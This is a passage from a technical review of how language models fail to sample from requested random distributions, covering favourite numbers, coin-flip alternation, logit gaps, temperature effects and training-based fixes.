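A model's favourite can also change with the prompt. In Ansari's tests, Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of at least 96% at N=30. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) used other wordings and let the same model write its own words before the number. The model then split almost evenly between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%).

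Huang and Liu could also change a model's favourite answer by altering a single value inside the network. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40 in 16 new wordings, it answered 17 about 2% of the time normally and about 77% of the time with that value set to zero. A strong preference for one number can therefore depend on a small part of the computation, although this doesn't explain how the preference arose.

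### Different languages, different numbers

Coronado-Blázquez tested whether models' favourite numbers depend on the language of the prompt by asking six models for numbers in three ranges, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The experiment used 100 independent calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total.

When asked for a number from 1 to 10, models most often chose 7 overall, but not in every language. DeepSeek-R1 most often chose 5 when the prompt was in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 most often chose 8 in Chinese and Russian. Gemini 2.0 at temperature 2 chose 7 in every English call, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. When asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5, it favoured 1, which models almost never chose in the other languages.

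Human favourites vary by culture too. Gauvrit and Delahaye cite studies in which 9 was more popular than 7 in Nigeria, and people in Turkey preferred 3. Coronado-Blázquez didn't compare the models' answers with those of people who speak each language, so the results don't show whether the models' language differences match cultural ones.

Raising the temperature had a limited effect on how varied the answers were. Mistral's answers barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 2, while GPT-4o-mini went from one distinct answer to six when asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10. Even where a higher temperature helped, the same numbers usually kept recurring. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100 at a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave only eight different numbers in 100 calls, and a run of 1,000 calls added two more. At a temperature of 2, 10% to 15% of its responses contained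 nonsense after the number.

### Coin flips start with heads and alternate too often

Psychologists have studied imagined coin flips for decades, so the task is useful for comparing models with people. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) gave it to six models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. When they asked for one fair flip at temperature 1, the share of heads ranged from 81% for Qwen to 100% for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

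People also tend to start with heads. *'Heads or tails?'* (Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti, 2014) found that about 80% of people begin an imagined sequence of flips this way, and attributed it to the phrase "heads or tails". Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite figures of 87% when the instructions mention heads first and 67% when they mention tails first.

Changing the order of heads and tails in the prompt shifted the two models in opposite directions. When tails came first, the share of sequences that began with heads rose from 47% to 91% for Qwen and fell from 76% to 50% for GPT-3.5. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because they were measured at a temperature of 1.5, at which more than half of both models' responses were unusable.

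Van Koevering and Kleinberg also asked for 20 coin flips in one response and examined them in overlapping windows of eight. A fair coin changes sides half the time, or 3.5 times per window on average. People switch about 60% of the time. Most models switched about five times per window, or roughly 70% of the time, even at higher temperatures. These models also produced too few long runs and almost never wrote three heads in a row.

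GPT-4 shows the extreme form of this bias. It gave another head a probability of about 0.1% after a single head, and about the same after four in a row. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, but GPT-4 was far more rigid than people. Other models were less regular. After four heads, Llama 3 gave a fifth head a probability of 74%, and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote runs of five or more.

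To measure how predictable the sequences were, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the probabilities for the eighth flip from the previous seven, and scored it by its average squared error. For a fair coin, the best strategy is to predict 50% every time, which gives an error of 0.25. The best predictions of human sequences have an error just above 0.24, so people are hard to predict despite their biases. Most of the models' sequences were easier to predict than people's. The error was about 0.15 for the small version of Llama 3, but about 0.25 for the small Llama 3.1, close to a fair coin.

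The same tendency appears with more than two options. Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro could see its earlier draws, it tended to avoid digits from about the last ten. People vary in this tendency. In Wang and colleagues' lottery data, frequent players avoided recent winning numbers, but infrequent players favoured them.

### Do models copy coin flips from their training text?

A model that had memorized particular coin-flip sequences should be able to finish one it had started. Van Koevering and Kleinberg took sequences that five models had written, gave each model the first four or ten flips, and asked for the rest. The new flips matched the old ones about half the time, as expected by chance, and no continuation matched exactly.

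Llama 3 was a partial exception. It began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. The researchers found no sign that this opening is unusually common in public training text.

A search of public text found very few coin-flip sequences that models could copy. The 115,000 documents searched from a statistics forum contained 13 sequences of at least ten flips, and much larger samples of web text and Wikipedia contained almost none. Strings of the letters H and T do appear in training text, but mostly in computer code, where an H usually follows another H, the opposite of the models' habit. The search covered only samples of public text, so it can't rule out examples in a company's private post-training data.

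Their tests of tokenization are harder to interpret. When spaces separate the flips, each flip is its own token, and the models still alternate too much. When the researchers asked for an unbroken string such as "HTHT", Llama 3's switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% expected from a fair coin, while GPT-4's fell only from 68% to 60%. The format clearly affects how often models switch, but it isn't the only cause of their excess alternation.

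Another test blocked Llama 3.1 from using tokens that contain several flips, and its switching rate didn't change. The researchers take this as evidence that tokenization doesn't explain the rate. However, the model hadn't used any such tokens in the unblocked runs, so blocking them couldn't have changed the rate.

The bias also appeared in tasks that didn't mention coins, and it was strongest when models had to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control. Llama 3.1 switched groups about 80% of the time, so anyone who knew one patient's group could usually guess the next patient's.

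### The order of the options

When models choose among words instead of numbers, their favourite can depend on the order of the words in the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick uniformly at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and they chose "up" most often. When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right". The third word in the list was a favourite both times.

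Similarly, Gemini models usually put the correct answer at C when they write multiple-choice questions. The letter seems to matter as well as the position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that removing the letters beside the options raised the odds of a model putting the correct answer first by about 76%. One model showed the opposite effect and put it third in 48.5% of questions.

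In the lottery data, players preferred numbers near the centre of the form and avoided those at the edges, which is a rough human parallel. But a model that puts the answer first when the letters are removed isn't favouring the centre.

### How much comes from imitating people?

Imitation is the obvious explanation for these similarities, since models learn from human text. Models may have learned which numbers people give when asked for a random one, rather than repeating whichever numbers appear most often. Coronado-Blázquez argues against simple repetition because models almost never answer 1, which is the most common leading digit in many collections of numbers (Benford's law).

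DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning provides some support for this. In one response that Coronado-Blázquez reproduces in full, the reasoning describes 10 as too obvious and 42 as a possible cliché. This resembles Kubovy and Psotka's account of people trying to look spontaneous. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because the model's final answer often differed from the number chosen in its reasoning.

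Base models offer a better test because they haven't been through post-training. Most of them favour 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and they partly avoid the endpoints. Their answers are also about as uneven as people's. In YouGov's survey, 33% of people chose 7, compared with the 10% expected from an even distribution, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is at least 0.23. On the same range, the median TV from an even distribution is 0.19 for Ansari's base models and 0.74 for tuned models. Imitation could explain the mild bias in base models, but it can't by itself explain why tuned models' answers are so much more uneven than people's.

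The avoidance of round numbers is harder to explain as imitation of ordinary text, because base models don't avoid them. Ansari suggests that post-training data may carry human habits of number choice, but couldn't test this because the data aren't public. The models also lack some human habits. In *Not all numbers are equal*, Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found that adults favour small numbers when they generate random sequences from 1 to 10, and that lottery players do too. By contrast, most of the models in Coronado-Blázquez's study leaned towards large numbers.

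## Can models describe distributions that they fail to sample from?

A model that keeps returning the same "random" answer may have misunderstood the request. It may also have understood the request but given the possible answers the wrong probabilities. Or the probabilities may be right, and the sampler may distort them.

Each explanation predicts a different result. A model that misunderstands a request for 70% A and 30% B should also describe the split incorrectly. If the model assigns the wrong probabilities, the error will appear in its logits before sampling. If only the sampler is at fault, the logits will match the target, but the frequencies of the sampled answers won't.

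### A request for 70/30

In July 2026, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. They used temperature 1 and no truncation. The model answered A in all 200 independent calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

In one test, GPT-4o also followed the rule about which answers were allowed but not the rule about how often to give them. The target was 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls.

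GPT-4o uses the percentages in the prompt, but only to find the likelier option. It also answered A every time when the prompt didn't mention probabilities, so its earlier answers could have come from a preference for A. But when the researchers swapped the percentages, giving A 30% and B 70%, it answered B in all 200 calls. This fits the step that Yang and Zhang found.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. Eight prompts asked for one value per call, with 200 calls per target. The other two asked for the whole distribution at once. The table gives GPT-4o's average TV over the five targets.

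| What the prompt did | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Asked for one value, with no further help | 0.52 |
| Reported the model's measured bias | 0.47 |
| Apologized for unclear instructions and restated the target | 0.48 |
| Described the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Named the bias and told the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Showed 20 example values in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Told the model to reason silently in four steps | 0.43 |
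| Gave a sampling procedure to work through in writing | 0.48 |
| Asked for a list of 20 values | 0.03 |
| Asked for the probabilities as text | 0.03 |

Only two of the 40 results from the eight prompts for single values had a TV below 0.20. A later section explains why the written procedure failed. To score the written probabilities, the researchers drew 200 values from them with an ordinary random number generator. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on these targets with 200 draws, so 0.03 is as good a score as this test can detect.

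When GPT-4o writes "70% A, 30% B", it is describing the distribution it was asked for. Its own distribution in this experiment was 100% A, so the correct description is no evidence of self-knowledge. Self-knowledge would not have been enough to fix the problem either. When one prompt told the model what it had been doing, for example that it had answered 3 in 94.5% of earlier runs, the average TV fell only from 0.52 to 0.47.

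Other models show the same gap as GPT-4o. On the same five targets, the average TV for single values ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. When asked for lists, these models and two others all came within 0.05 of every target. GPT-5.4 did vary its answers, giving its most common answer 77% of the time in one run on the 70/30 target.

### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

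Describing a 70/30 split is a weak test of a model's knowledge if the prompt already contains the numbers, because the model has to do little more than copy them. Jang and colleagues therefore also used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. For these questions, GPT-4o had to estimate the distribution of American opinion itself.

Researchers who simulate surveys usually give the model a persona, a short description of a respondent, and collect one answer per call. One team asked each question once for each of 100 personas, which specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from the real survey results. When the team instead asked GPT-4o to estimate the population's answers in one call, without personas, the average TV was 0.22, which is less than half as large but still a considerable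 error.

The team also ran each of 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times. In 57 of the pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. In 80, it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

This repetition isn't necessarily a mistake, since a real respondent might also answer consistently, although the many people who fit any one persona don't all agree. If the 100 personas differed in the right way, a fixed answer from each could still add up to a realistic total. The personas' demographics don't seem to be the problem, because matching them to the people who actually answered each question didn't reduce the error (the TV was 0.48).

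Varying the prompt did reduce the error. Randomly changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona text lowered the average TV from 0.46 to 0.36. Across 20 questions that the researchers examined more closely, the error fell most where these changes had made the answers to repeated calls more varied. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The rigid answers therefore seem to cause part of the survey error. But much of the variety in this workaround comes from the program that shuffles the prompts, rather than from the model's probabilities for any one prompt.

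### The error is there before the draw

GPT-4o's logits show why it never answered B. The difference between two logits, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers. For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues found a gap of 14.75 nats between A and B, or odds of about 2.5 million to one in favor of A. Even a perfect sampler will almost never draw B in 200 calls at those odds.

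The instruction to choose A 70% of the time widened the gap, which was 6.5 nats without it. On an uneven five-way target, the corresponding instruction increased the gap between the top two options from zero to more than 16 nats. The network seems to use the stated percentages as evidence about which answer is best, so mentioning them makes the favoured answer even more likely.

The temperature near 17 mentioned earlier comes from a short calculation. At temperature T, the odds between A and B are e raised to the power of gap/T. For a 70/30 split, those odds must equal 0.7/0.3:

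gap / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847, so T = gap / 0.847

A gap of 14 nats needs a temperature of about 16.5, and the measured gap of 14.75 needs about 17.4. At the API's maximum of 2, the measured gap would still give odds of about 1,600 to one. At a temperature of 17, even a token 34 nats below the top answer would be about 14% as likely as that answer. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the sampler would mostly draw nonsense.

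A three-way target of 50%, 30% and 20% provides a check on the sampler, because the log-probability gap between the top two answers was small enough for the second to appear. The gap of 3.75 nats implies that the top answer comes up about 43 times as often as the second, or roughly 98% to 2%. The 200 calls produced those shares, so the sampler was drawing correctly from probabilities that did not match the target.

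Other studies found the same thing in models whose full output probabilities were available. Abaskohi and colleagues calculated the probability of each possible answer from Llama 3.2 1B. On the two tasks that they plotted, the probabilities closely matched the frequencies of the sampled answers, and both differed from the target distribution. Arabi and colleagues computed a small Qwen model's distribution exactly, without sampling, for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes each. The median total variation distance from the target was 0.37.

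This evidence comes from models that answer immediately. It doesn't show where the choice is made when a model reasons first.

### Can temperature repair the probabilities?

Published temperature tests seem to give conflicting results. Gu and colleagues started from the recommended settings for Qwen3 and changed one at a time, trying temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p values from 0.1 to 1, and several values of top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. The outputs didn't come close to passing their statistical tests at any setting. The models kept their biases, such as favouring 5 and 7 among the digits. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 didn't work either, and the models increasingly broke the answer format or gave extreme values.

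Jang and colleagues found that changing temperature or top-p had little effect on 13 of their survey questions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered GPT-4o's average TV from 0.49 to 0.46, and adjusting top-p changed it by at most about 0.01. Arabi and colleagues used the right answers to choose the best temperature for each of 100 targets, which removed 19% of the small Qwen model's median excess TV.

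By contrast, Abaskohi and colleagues found large gains. The table shows the percentage of text and code tasks that three models passed under KS@100.

| Temperature | Nemotron-3 Super 120B | Ministral 3 3B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 34.2 | 19.2 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 39.6 | 19.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

Most of Nemotron's rise happens below T = 1. At 0.1, the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token, so raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 mostly removes a distortion that the sampler introduced. Going from 1 to 1.2, which flattens the model's own distribution, adds only about five points, and Nemotron still fails about 60% of the tasks.

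The studies also set very different standards. KS@100 allows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference of up to about 0.22, whereas the limit is about 0.04 for a test with 1,024 answers and the usual 5% threshold. The best result in Gu and colleagues' sweep, for a bell curve at T = 1.8, clearly failed their test, with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁸. If that run also used 1,024 answers, the difference was about 0.09, which would usually pass KS@100.

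Raising the temperature helps only with certain kinds of error. If a model's probabilities are centred in the right place but too narrow, flattening them brings them closer to the target. This is probably the case for some of Nemotron's numerical tasks. Flattening does much less for a model that favours the wrong answers. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B Think, with reasoning off, gave 3 a probability of 69% and 1 a probability of 0.02% when asked for a random digit. At T = 2, these would become about 40% and 0.7%. Even at T = 10, the model would still produce 3 more than twice as often as 1.

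*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) explains this limit mathematically. It measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Raising the temperature never increases that chance. A suitable temperature can usually produce any level of variety between always giving the model's most likely answer and choosing evenly among all possible answers, but the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right distribution.

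Suppose the target is 70% heads and the model gives tails a probability of 90%. Raising the temperature to about 2.6 lowers that probability to 70%. Two sampled answers will then agree as often as two draws from the target would, but the TV is still 0.40 because the model favours tails instead of heads. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found the same problem in ordinary text. At a temperature of about 1.9, an OLMo model's output was as varied as its training data but still didn't match the data's distribution.

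The same mismatch can occur within a single benchmark. Nemotron's KS@100 improved with temperature, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance from the target, rose steadily from 0.32 at T = 0.1 to 0.45 at T = 1.5. The answers became spread out enough to pass more of the tests, while the detailed shape of their distribution moved further from the target.

### Is describing simply an easier task?

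One could object that comparing descriptions with samples is unfair because describing is easier. Jang and colleagues agree that it is easier for current instruction-tuned models, and their experiments with lists help explain why.

They gave GPT-4o the same list prompt on four targets but varied the number of values requested. A "list" of one value failed as badly as ordinary sampling, with a TV between 0.30 and 0.60. With two values, the TV fell to between 0 and 0.30, and with 20 it was at most 0.08. The list prompt therefore didn't make the model better at drawing a single value, and helped only when the model could list several values in the right proportions.

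The lists weren't random, either. The researchers compared the order of the values across ten separate lists for each target, and the correlation was always at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. GPT-4o alternated heads and tails for a fair coin, and tended to group equal values together for an uneven five-way target. It was writing nearly the same list each time, so its accurate totals were another way of describing the distribution.

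A model that always gives its best answer will describe a distribution well, since a description has one correct answer, but it will sample badly because sampling requires different answers to the same prompt. In this sense the objection is right, but the difficulty doesn't come from extra computation. To make a 70/30 choice between two tokens at T = 1, the network only has to put their logits 0.85 apart. Models can also apply the requested probabilities when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, and Qwen3 32B correctly converted it into a choice among four directions with unequal probabilities.

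Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference either. Across the 100 survey questions, the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions were practically unrelated to the errors in its pooled persona answers (a correlation of 0.008). Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were more accurate than its pooled answers, with an average TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

However, models can't describe every distribution that they recognize. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of six families, though the prompts generally included the parameters, which made this a modest test. When the model had to write out the probability of each outcome, its descriptions were about as inaccurate as its samples, with a median TV of 0.71. Writing out a Poisson distribution requires calculating a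 probability for every value, whereas a 70/30 split can be copied from the prompt.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared how accurately models describe the distribution of human behaviour with how accurately they simulate it. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the distribution, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's choices and last at describing them.

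## How does training create the bias, and can training remove it?

A model's probabilities are already biased before the sampler draws, so the bias must come from training. Ansari's results suggest that it comes from post-training, because the tuned models chose numbers far less evenly than the base models. But that study tested only number choices, and it gave the base and tuned models different prompts. Other researchers have tracked individual models across training stages, and some have tried to train the bias away.

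### Base models and their tuned versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four post-trained versions of it. One was Meta's own assistant. The other three came from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The first of these three was trained only on example answers, the second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the third went through the full recipe, including reinforcement learning. West and Potts tested each version at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

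Researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from independent calls. The base models chose 7 most often but were otherwise fairly even. The tuned models chose 7 much more often, and Meta's assistant gave it most of the time. The tuned models' chi-squared scores, which measure distance from an even distribution, were roughly ten or more times higher than the base models' scores. The larger models scored worse than the smaller ones in every version.

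When the prompt asked for ten numbers in one response, the totals for each number became more even. At the larger size, the three Tülu versions' totals were closer to even than the base model's. They did this by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers most often contain three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, but every tuned model most often produced none.

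West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities and played the move that beats their most likely move. A player that chooses each move with equal probability breaks even on average against this opponent. The large base model lost 49% of rounds and won 34%, while Meta's large assistant lost 67% and won 17%. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

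The gap was wider in a hiding game with seven hiding places, where a player who chose each place equally often would escape about 86% of the time. The large base model escaped in 76% of rounds, and its tuned versions in 31% to 53%. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original but the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

The models that did best on standard benchmarks tended to do worst on these tasks. West and Potts suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two kinds of skill. But a correlation among versions of one model can't establish that, and some of the fixes described below improve sampling without lowering benchmark scores.

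### Where in post-training does the error grow?

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same five targets they had used to test ten prompts on GPT-4o. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on these targets.

| Model | Base, mean TV | Tuned, mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also sampled poorly. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by a TV of at least 0.30. Tuning did not worsen results on every target. The tuned Llama matched the 70/30 split almost exactly, with a TV of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

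Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. According to its public description, the tuned Mistral model learned from example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its error more than doubled.

OLMo 2 7B's developers released the model after each stage of post-training, so the error can be tracked from stage to stage. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so these figures show where the error grew but not what any stage would do by itself. For instance, the last stage added the least error, but it started from a model that was already far from the targets.

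Extra training alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after further training on trillions of tokens, mostly code, with no instruction tuning. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

### Turning the tuning up and down

These comparisons have the same weakness as Ansari's, which is that the models received different prompts. Jang and colleagues showed the base models three example questions with answers, but gave the tuned models only the question, in chat format.

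To remove this difference, the team gave every model the same prompt and varied only the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the change that tuning made. The researchers multiplied this change by a number α and added it back to the base model:

new weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the released tuned model. Setting α = 1.25 extends the change between them by a quarter in the same direction. The table gives the mean TV on the five targets and the average probability of the network's most likely answer.

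| α | OLMo 2, mean TV | OLMo 2, favourite | Qwen2.5, mean TV | Qwen2.5, favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 40% | 0.248 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 46% | 0.379 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

(The OLMo 2 columns cover only the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers.)

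In both models, the error grows with the size of the change in weights, although the first quarter of the change has no effect in OLMo 2. The prompt was identical throughout, so the weights must be responsible. The prompt also had some effect on Qwen2.5, whose tuned version scored 0.540 in chat format and 0.459 with the prompt used here. When the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 get the same prompt, about three quarters of the original gap between them remains.

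Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities themselves. The OLMo 3 reasoning model that put 69% on the digit 3 when it had to answer immediately had a TV of 0.65 from an even choice. Its base model gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, for a TV of 0.11. The Qwen3 8B base model was about as even as the OLMo one, but its tuned version put 97% of the probability on two digits. Both tuned models normally reason before they answer, so answering immediately is unusual for them.

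### Different measures, different verdicts

Abaskohi and colleagues ran their benchmark of 398 text and code tasks on three small base models and their tuned versions. In all three pairs, the base model has the higher listed KS@100, the percentage of tasks that a model passes, which is consistent with these results. They wrote that tuning modestly raised KS@100, but they seem to have misread the sign of the differences.

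| Model | KS@100, base | KS@100, tuned | Divergence, base | Divergence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 17.8 | 16.6 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 16.6 | 13.3 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.3 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Ministral's lead amounts to five tasks, which is too few to mean much. Llama 3.2 1B passed 45 tasks before tuning and 11 after.

The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better. Tuning lowered Ministral's divergence considerably. Abaskohi and colleagues explain that base models give more varied answers but sometimes impossible ones, such as a value outside the distribution's range. Tuning removes many of these errors but often makes the answers less varied.

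A few stray values have little effect on KS@100. Three impossible numbers among 100 answers can shift the Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference by at most 0.03, and a model can still pass with a difference of about 0.22. The divergence has no such tolerance, so a base model can have a better pass rate but a worse divergence than a tuned one. Whether tuning helped depends on whether stray answers or missing ones matter more to the user.

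### Why rewards for single answers don't preserve the odds

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. Training therefore pushes up the average reward, which is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward:

average reward = Σ p(x) r(x)

If "Heads" and "Tails" earn the same reward, any split between them gives the same average reward. Suppose "Tails" earns 0.80 and "Heads" earns 0.81, perhaps because of a slight bias in the program that scores answers. The average reward is then 0.80 + 0.01 × p(Heads), which is highest when the model always says "Heads". Jang and colleagues conclude that rewarding each answer on its own favors always giving the same answer, though they didn't test this by training a model with a different reward.

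Developers often limit the effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(reward gap / β). The penalty prevents complete collapse, but a small preference can still overwhelm the starting odds. With β at 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 in favor of heads multiplies the odds of heads by e⁵, or about 148, so a model that started at 50% heads would end at 99.3%.

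This argument doesn't explain why the error also grows during fine-tuning on example answers, where there is no reward. There, the model's loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the example's answer. If 70% of the examples say A and 30% say B, the average loss for a model that gives A a probability of p is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. Because of the logarithm, the loss is very large whenever B appears and the model has given it almost no probability. Training with this loss therefore teaches a model the right frequencies if the examples contain them. A collection with one polished answer to each question doesn't show how often other answers should appear. That could explain the first rise in OLMo 2, but Jang and colleagues did not isolate its cause.

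### Fine-tuning on the right frequencies

The same loss can repair a model if the examples have the right frequencies. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*. They worked with three tuned models, including Google's Gemma, which answered "Anya" about 40% of the time when asked for a random first name. They trained each model to match its probabilities to a target distribution, adjusting fewer than 0.1% as many parameters as the full model contains.

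An even choice among the numbers from 1 to 10 has an entropy of 3.32 bits. The models' answers had between 1.5 and 2.7 bits before training and about 3.3 bits after it. For first names, the training target was a sample of 200 American baby names, yet most of the names the trained models produced were not in it. In 1,000 calls, Llama 2 produced 129 different names before training and 490 after it.

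The habit also carried over to kinds of task left out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained on five kinds of task, such as picking fruits, dates and countries, and tested on a sixth. Answers on the sixth became more varied each time, though less so for countries and fruits than when training had included them. But most of these tests rewarded variety, and a model can learn to vary its answers without learning to follow a stated 70/30 split.

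In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on a much wider range of targets. The models came from four developers and had between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one number. The training set covered 24 families of distributions, and the team held back another 12 for testing.

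They compared two ways of teaching the targets. In soft-target training, a program lists the valid answers with their probabilities and calculates the right next-token distribution at every step. For an even pick from 1 to 100, this calculation gives an opening "1" a probability of 12%. Training then adjusts the network's whole distribution to match.

Hard-target training doesn't require that calculation, because a program draws numbers from the target distribution and the model trains on them as ordinary example answers. One example shows only that a number, such as 37, came up once, so the model needs many draws for each prompt. The researchers used about ten times as many updates for this method, but with equal numbers of updates, the two methods' results were statistically indistinguishable.

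Both methods worked on distributions that were not in the training data. The typical Wasserstein distance, scaled to the width of the target, fell by a factor of two to four. The new families included a mixture of bell curves with four separate peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range. When Baldelli and colleagues reworded the prompts in four ways, the trained models' worst results still beat the original models' best.

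The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary random number generator is exact and takes less compute when the target distribution is written down. Training is more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has listed the valid answers. The table shows how soft-target training affected answers to such requests in four of the models. The first two columns give the average number of different answers in 100 calls, and the last two give a combined score on five general tests.

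| Model | Different answers, before | After | General score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11 | 49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 73 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Variety rose significantly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three, including both Llama models. The clearest side effect was a substantial drop in scores on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning, taught the models to answer too briefly. Scores fell most in the smallest models, while several larger ones improved overall.

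Some gains came with unusable output. After soft-target training, GPT-OSS spread the correct answers to its multiple-choice questions much more evenly, and their TV from an even split fell from 0.17 to 0.06. But far fewer of its responses were complete questions with four options and a marked answer, and only complete questions count toward the TV.

### A reward that depends on the other answers

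Reinforcement learning can also teach frequencies if the reward for each answer depends on the other answers. Arabi and colleagues adapted a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO collects a group of independent answers, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

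The obvious reward, the distance between the group's frequencies and the target, teaches the model nothing, however good or bad the group is. The distance is measured for the whole group, so every answer receives the same score. If that score is −0.2, the average is also −0.2, and subtracting the average leaves zero.

One way around this is to split a large group into smaller ones and compare their scores. Arabi and colleagues tried this with four groups of 64 answers, and the median TV on the main training targets started and ended at 0.55. When a group scores well by chance, every answer in it gets credit, including answers that the model already gives too often. The score can also favour the wrong distribution. For some targets, a model scores better on average if it never produces outcomes with a probability below 1 in 64.

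The researchers therefore looked for a separate score for each answer. They began with the squared distance between the model's probabilities p and the target probabilities q:

D = Σ (p(x) − q(x))²

The derivative of D with respect to p(x) is 2(p(x) − q(x)). To reduce D, training should push each outcome in the opposite direction, by 2(q(x) − p(x)). This is positive for an outcome that the model gives too rarely and negative for one that it gives too often. The exact p(x) is usually unknown, but the other answers in the group provide an estimate:

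reward = 2 × (target probability of this answer − its frequency among the other answers)

An answer doesn't count towards its own frequency, because including it would slightly favour concentrating on fewer outcomes.

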